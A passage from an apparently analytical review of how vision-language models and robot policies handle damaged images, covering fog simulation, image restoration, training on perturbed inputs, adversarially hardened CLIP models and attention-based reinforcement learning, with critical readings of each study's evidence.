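The acceptance rates are uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99 per cent of real bad-weather photographs but only 44 per cent of the simulated ones, far fewer than the other two judges did. Ruck and colleagues did not check the scores against human judgements, and they recommend using them only to rank the editors. Using VLMs as judges is a particular problem if the pictures will later be used to test VLMs, because the judges and the tested models may miss the same faults.

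### Simulated damage and real damage

A simulation can look convincing and still affect a model differently from the real condition. Fog shows why. A simple filter lays the same haze over the whole picture, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) describes a simulation that takes this into account. If $J(x)$ is the clear image at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ the distance to the object there, $A$ the brightness of the fog and $V$ the visibility in metres, the foggy image is

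$$I(x)=J(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-3.912\,d(x)/V}$$

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a road sign 10 metres away keeps 68 per cent of its original contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 14 per cent. The distant sign also looks smaller. A uniform haze with the same average strength would remove too much contrast from the near sign and too little from the distant one, so a test that used it could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether fog or small size causes the errors.

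*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tests whether simulations lead to the same choice between systems as real conditions do. It compares two camera trackers based on neural networks, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, which estimate the path of a moving vehicle from video and, unlike VLMs, do not process language. The comparison measures how far each tracker's estimated path lies from the true one.

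The kind of simulation changed which tracker seemed better. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons under simple image filters, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons under simulations that used depth or other physical structure where it applied. The researchers then combined effects, such as rain with a change of contrast, and compared the results with real drives. The table shows which tracker was more accurate and by how many metres.

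| Simulated condition | Better in simulation | Real condition | Better on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 17.96 | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 16.40 |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.27 | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 5.15 |
| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.51 | Cloudy evening | DPVO, by 10.85 |

The rain and fog simulations preserved the real ranking, but the simple lighting simulation reversed it. Thomas and colleagues suggest that changing brightness and contrast leaves out headlights, camera noise, automatic exposure and the longer blur of moving objects in the dark.

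The evidence for this pattern is weak. With only two trackers, random guesses would match the real ranking in at least two of the three conditions half the time. The fog simulation was compared with a "fog-like" winter morning. Each real condition was also represented by a single drive on a different route from the simulated one, and the trackers' ranking varied between routes even in clean video, so the evening result might be due to the route. The route cannot explain the reversal between simple filters and physical simulations, because those comparisons all used the same drive.

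A fixed camera beside a road could provide a better comparison for VLMs. It would photograph the same signs in clear weather and in real fog, and a tester could add simulated fog to the clear pictures. If the VLM misread the same signs in both sets of foggy pictures, the simulation would be a reasonable substitute for real fog on that road.

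## What makes the models more robust, and does knowing the cause help?

If a VLM misreads road signs in fog, an engineer can remove the fog from the photographs, train the model on foggy ones, or change how the model uses the image while it reasons. For each remedy, the engineer needs to know how much accuracy it recovers on damaged inputs, how much it loses on clean ones, and whether it helps with damage it wasn't designed for.

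### Repairing the picture first

Repairing the input leaves the model unchanged, so it also works for commercial models that users can't retrain. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested such repairs on questions about relations between objects. Rotating the images by 90 degrees lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 88.5 to 82.6 per cent on multiple-choice questions from the Reefknot dataset, and from 89.8 to 58.8 per cent on yes-or-no questions from the MMRel dataset.

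Some of the drop in MMRel scores may not reflect errors, because a quarter turn changes "left of" into "above" or "below". Shin and colleagues kept the original answers, reasoning that people mentally turn a picture upright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 30.5 per cent on the turned MMRel pictures, far below chance, so it may have judged positions as they appeared after the turn, or usually answered "no".

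Telling GPT-5.1 in the prompt how the picture had been turned hardly helped, but turning the picture back did. A small separate model detected the orientation correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, and after correction GPT-5.1's accuracy was within half a point of its accuracy on unturned pictures for all four groups of Reefknot questions. Shin and colleagues describe their remedies as partial, but this one removed almost the whole loss. Quarter turns are easy to correct because they destroy no information and can be reversed exactly. Shin and colleagues did not test smaller tilts or report how often the detector would wrongly turn an upright picture, which is the main risk for clean inputs.

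They also used image-restoration models on four kinds of mild damage. The table gives GPT-5.1's accuracy in per cent.

| Damage | MMRel, damaged | MMRel, restored | R-Bench, damaged | R-Bench, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | – | 80.2 | – |
| Gaussian blur | 86.7 | 89.3 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Impulse noise | 87.3 | 89.0 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Pixelation | 86.6 | 89.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Saturated colour | 85.5 | 87.7 | 78.0 | 77.4 |

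On MMRel, restoration recovered between half and about 85 per cent of the lost accuracy. On R-Bench, Shin and colleagues report that losses of 9 to 12 points remained after restoration, and conclude that cleaner pictures do not reliably improve reasoning about relations. But they appear to have subtracted the R-Bench scores from 89.8, the clean score for MMRel. Compared with R-Bench's own clean score, saturated colour lowered accuracy by about two points, which restoration did not recover, and the other perturbations caused no loss.

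The MMRel gains may be somewhat overstated, because Shin and colleagues chose between restored versions using three image-quality measures that normally compare a picture with its clean original, which a user would not have. They also left out weather and geometric changes, so the results don't show whether restoration can undo elastic distortion, one of the most harmful changes in VLM-RobustBench. Restoration could also introduce errors, since a model that fills in plausible detail could turn a blurred 30 into a sharp 80.

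### Training on damaged inputs

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, trained robot policies to cope with damage. Their benchmark has 12 changes to the instruction and 16 to the camera image, and they held some of these back to test whether the training carried over. They argue that clean and damaged inputs pull a policy in opposite directions: clean inputs reward attention to fine detail, and damaged ones reward ignoring it. They therefore train in two stages. Let $\ell$ be the error in the actions that policy $\pi_\theta$ predicts for a demonstration $\tau$, and $\delta$ a random perturbation:

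$$\theta^{1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta;\delta(\tau))\big]$$

$$\theta^{2}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta;\tau)\big],\quad\text{starting from }\theta^{1}$$

The first stage begins with damaged instructions and moves on to damaged images. Within each part, the damage increases in three steps on a scale from 0 to 1. For a partly hidden image, the scale is the share of the image that is covered. The second stage uses only clean demonstrations.

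The table shows OpenVLA's average success rates (%) in the LIBERO simulator. "Mixed training" combines clean and damaged inputs in a single stage.

| Training | Text changes, trained | Text changes, held out | Image changes, trained | Image changes, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Mixed training | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| First stage only | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
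| Both stages | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from training on damaged inputs, regardless of the order. Mixed training alone provides nearly nine tenths of the gain on the text changes used in training, and almost all of the much smaller gain on image changes. The first stage alone left the policy slightly worse on damaged images than it was originally, so the return to clean demonstrations matters too.

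Success rates on clean inputs changed only slightly, by −1.0 points for OpenVLA, −0.8 for OpenVLA-OFT and +2.8 for $\pi_0$. The scores come in steps of a quarter of a point, which is consistent with 400 attempts per condition. With that many attempts, a difference of less than about six points could be chance.

Training on corrupted instructions could make a policy look robust by teaching it to ignore instructions. The results for $\pi_0$ rule this out if LIBERO's four task sets count equally. A policy that ignored its instructions would complete only about a tenth of the LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share one scene, so its average could not exceed about 78 per cent even if it completed every task in the other three sets. After training, $\pi_0$ averaged 89 per cent under the text changes it had trained on, up from 55. Under a held-out change that added descriptions of irrelevant objects to the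 instruction, its success rose only from 3 to 23 per cent.

Xie and colleagues conclude that robustness to unfamiliar image damage remains limited. Their test could hardly have shown a large gain for OpenVLA, because the held-out image damage barely affected the original policy, which succeeded on 70.3 per cent of clean attempts and 68.6 per cent of those with image damage. The held-out changes were also flickering versions of noise that the training already included. Only one of them, salt-and-pepper noise, clearly harmed the original policy, and training raised success under it from 56 to 62 per cent.

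A comparison with RobustVLA, an earlier method that also used Gaussian noise in training, is more informative. The test noise was strong enough that the original OpenVLA succeeded only 0.8 per cent of the time. The two-stage policy reached 1.0 per cent and RobustVLA 60.9 per cent. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training. Training with mild noise had therefore given OpenVLA almost no protection against strong noise of the same kind, although $\pi_0$ improved from 51.4 to 81.3 per cent in the same comparison.

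### Hardened models and naturally difficult pictures

Training can make a model worse at handling changes that the training did not cover. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further on adversarially altered images to improve their robustness.

One test was ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that several classifiers got wrong but that people identify about 90 per cent of the time. Another, RTA-100, has photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a handwritten label naming a different object. The hardened models classified 34.2 per cent of the pictures correctly on ImageNet-A and 31.6 per cent on RTA-100, worse than standard CLIP on both. The comparison is between families of models, three standard and six hardened, so differences in size or design could account for part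 of the gap. A stricter test would compare each hardened model with the model it was made from.

Jia and colleagues suggest that training against artificial changes does not generalise to natural difficulty. A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a visual clue consists of a pattern of lighter and darker pixels, $p_i=\pm1$, with contrast $c$ over $n$ pixels. An encoder that looks for this pattern gets a signal of

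$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(c\,p_i)=nc$$

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $b$ can remove a fraction $b/c$ of the signal from a feature with contrast $c$. If $b$ is 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels, the attacker can erase a skin texture with a contrast of 0.01 but can remove only 2 per cent of an outline with a contrast of 0.5. Hardening would therefore train the encoder to rely more on the outline and less on the texture. But if a frog is half hidden by leaves, its skin texture may be the best clue left.

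The same reasoning could apply to the misleading labels. Large printed letters have high contrast, so an attack limited to tiny changes can't erase them. A hardened model would therefore keep reading them while giving less weight to the object's finer details. Jia and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their heat maps show that hardening made CLIP's attention smoother and that written words still attracted it.

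Fog and heavy blur also change pixels by far more than an adversarial budget allows. A guarantee that covers every change within that budget doesn't apply to them, even though they aren't designed to fool the model.

### Teaching a model which differences matter

A robust model should give the same answer when fog covers a sign and a different one when the number on the sign changes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CF-VLM*, worked on the second ability. They used an image generator to make counterfactual pictures, which differ from an original in one important respect, such as the colour of an apple. For a photograph $I$ with caption $T$, edited versions $I_j$ and matching score $S$, one of their training losses is

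$$L=\Big[\max_j S(I_j,T)-S(I,T)+m\Big]_+$$

The loss is zero only if the original picture matches its caption better than every edited picture does, by a margin of at least $m$.

On ConMe, a test of fine distinctions between descriptions, Qwen-VL scored 79.5 per cent before training. Ordinary further training raised this to 82.6 per cent, training with altered captions to 84.1, and CF-VLM to 87.6. CF-VLM made a larger difference for a CLIP model on ARO, which tests whether a model notices changed properties and relations. The model scored 71.2 per cent with ordinary training and 89.4 with CF-VLM. Both are clean tasks, and none of the benchmarks listed for the main evaluation has corrupted images.

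There is little reason to expect the method to help in fog. The loss pushes a picture of a sign showing 80 away from the caption "a sign showing 30", but no part of it pulls clear and foggy pictures of the same sign together. Another loss requires the original picture and caption to score higher than an edited picture paired with its own correct caption. Since both captions are right, a model could satisfy this loss by learning to recognise generated images. That shortcut would not explain the gains on tests that change the caption of a real photograph, but it could make the model's scores depend on traces of image processing.

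### Looking at the image again

A model that reasons at length can drift away from the picture. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, measured when three open VLMs returned to it. Let $A_t$ be the share of attention that goes to the image when the model writes token $t$, and $\bar A_t$ the average share over the previous 16 tokens. The strength of a "visual revisit" is

$$z_t=\frac{[A_t-\bar A_t]_+}{\bar A_t}$$

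apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the share jumps from an average of 10 per cent to 25 per cent, the strength is 1.5.

Two interventions suggest that accuracy depends partly on these moments. When Kang and colleagues blocked attention to the image at the strongest revisits, accuracy fell by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 1.2 points when they blocked it at random other positions. When they raised attention at suitable positions in failed attempts, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while raising it at random positions lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

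RECAP uses revisits during reinforcement learning and adds nothing when the finished model answers questions. The model receives a reward only for its final answer, and training passes credit back to earlier steps, reducing it at each one. RECAP makes the credit shrink more slowly at revisits. If training multiplies the credit by 0.90 at each ordinary step and by 0.99 at each full revisit, a step ten places before the end gets 35 per cent of the credit with no revisits in between and 46 per cent with three.

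On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and unsupported answers, RECAP raised the three models' accuracy by 6.1 to 6.5 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for 2.4 to 2.7 of those points. Feeding image information back into the model at points during its answer, which needs no reinforcement learning, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 3.0 points. On two text-only tests, RECAP lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

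Most of these results are for undamaged pictures. Kang and colleagues also tested noise, compression, missing patches and reworded questions, which the training did not target, and report that RECAP stayed ahead of the other training methods. Its lead shrank most when many patches were missing. But RECAP was already about four points ahead on clean HallusionBench pictures, so its lead on perturbed inputs doesn't necessarily mean that its accuracy fell less. Returning to the image can't recover a digit that the vision encoder has already lost.

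### Does targeting known failures work better than adding more data?

RECAP provides a fairly well-controlled test of whether a good diagnosis leads to a better fix. Kang and colleagues kept the training method but replaced the revisit signal with other signals, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token or the size of its internal vectors. On HallusionBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.8 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning, 63.0 to 63.5 with the substitutes, and 66.6 with the revisit signal. Identifying a signal that affects the answer therefore helped, at least on clean images. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) also bases its fix on a diagnosis, which is that VLMs can usually detect that an object has turned but not by how much. Its method recovers rotation information from the model's internal vectors and supplies it as extra context, which improved the answers.

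*VisionPsy-Nano* tests a different kind of diagnosis, an automatic search for weaknesses in a small VLM with 460 million parameters. After the model goes through two stages of general training, a larger VLM, the teacher, questions it about images for 300 rounds. Of 17,811 graded answers, 78.3 per cent were at least partly wrong. The search added 24 weaknesses to the 13 the researchers had suspected, and found all 24 by round 51.

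The researchers grouped the weaknesses into six areas and trained a separate copy of the model on each. For questions the model had failed, the teacher wrote explanations, rewordings and harder versions. It then answered each new item without seeing the expected answer, and the researchers discarded items on which its answers were inconsistent. Finally, they merged the six copies into one model by combining the changes to their weights.

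They also trained copies on same-sized pools of randomly chosen examples. The table gives average scores on clean benchmarks for the best copy of each kind.

| Further training | Documents and text | Perception | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Random examples | 70.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 64.5 |
| Targeted examples | 72.5 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 65.2 |

Targeted training beat random training in all four areas, as the paper states, but the advantage was 2.2 points for documents and text and only 0.1 to 0.7 points in the others. In those other areas, targeted training did about as well as no further training.

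Even the advantage on documents may not come from the diagnosis. The comparison holds the starting model and the amount of data fixed, but the targeted examples included the teacher's explanations and several public collections of charts and documents. The training also used a loss that gives more weight to informative tokens. The paper does not say whether the random examples had the same kind of content or the same loss. Adding document questions without any search for failures might have worked as well. Most of the overall improvement came from general training, which raised the average over 17 benchmarks from 54.9 to 61.3. Targeted training and merging together added one more point.

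The search was more useful for a failure that the benchmarks could not detect. On 395 prompts that call for long answers, the original model got stuck repeating itself 4 times, and the merged model 17 times. The researchers then trained the merged model on pairs of its own answers to the same prompt, one that ended properly and one that did not, and it got stuck only once. They did not compare this with the same amount of untargeted preference training. But the earlier stages had made the repetition worse, so more training of that kind probably would not have fixed it.

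Neither *VisionPsy-Nano* nor the other studies described here compared targeted and untargeted repair on damaged images. Xie and colleagues, for example, chose their perturbations by hand. A fair comparison would start both repairs from the same model and use the same number of examples, training steps, answer quality, loss and number of trial runs. It would also need separate tests on clean images and on damage that neither repair included in training.

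A test of whether knowing the cause helps should also include training aimed at a wrong cause. In the road sign example, where small size caused the errors and snow only accompanied it, researchers could train one copy of the model on small signs in clear weather, one on snowy signs as they occur on country roads, and one on random signs. If the first did best, knowing the cause would have helped. The second might do nearly as well because most of its snowy signs would also be small, so its improvement would not show that snow had caused the errors.
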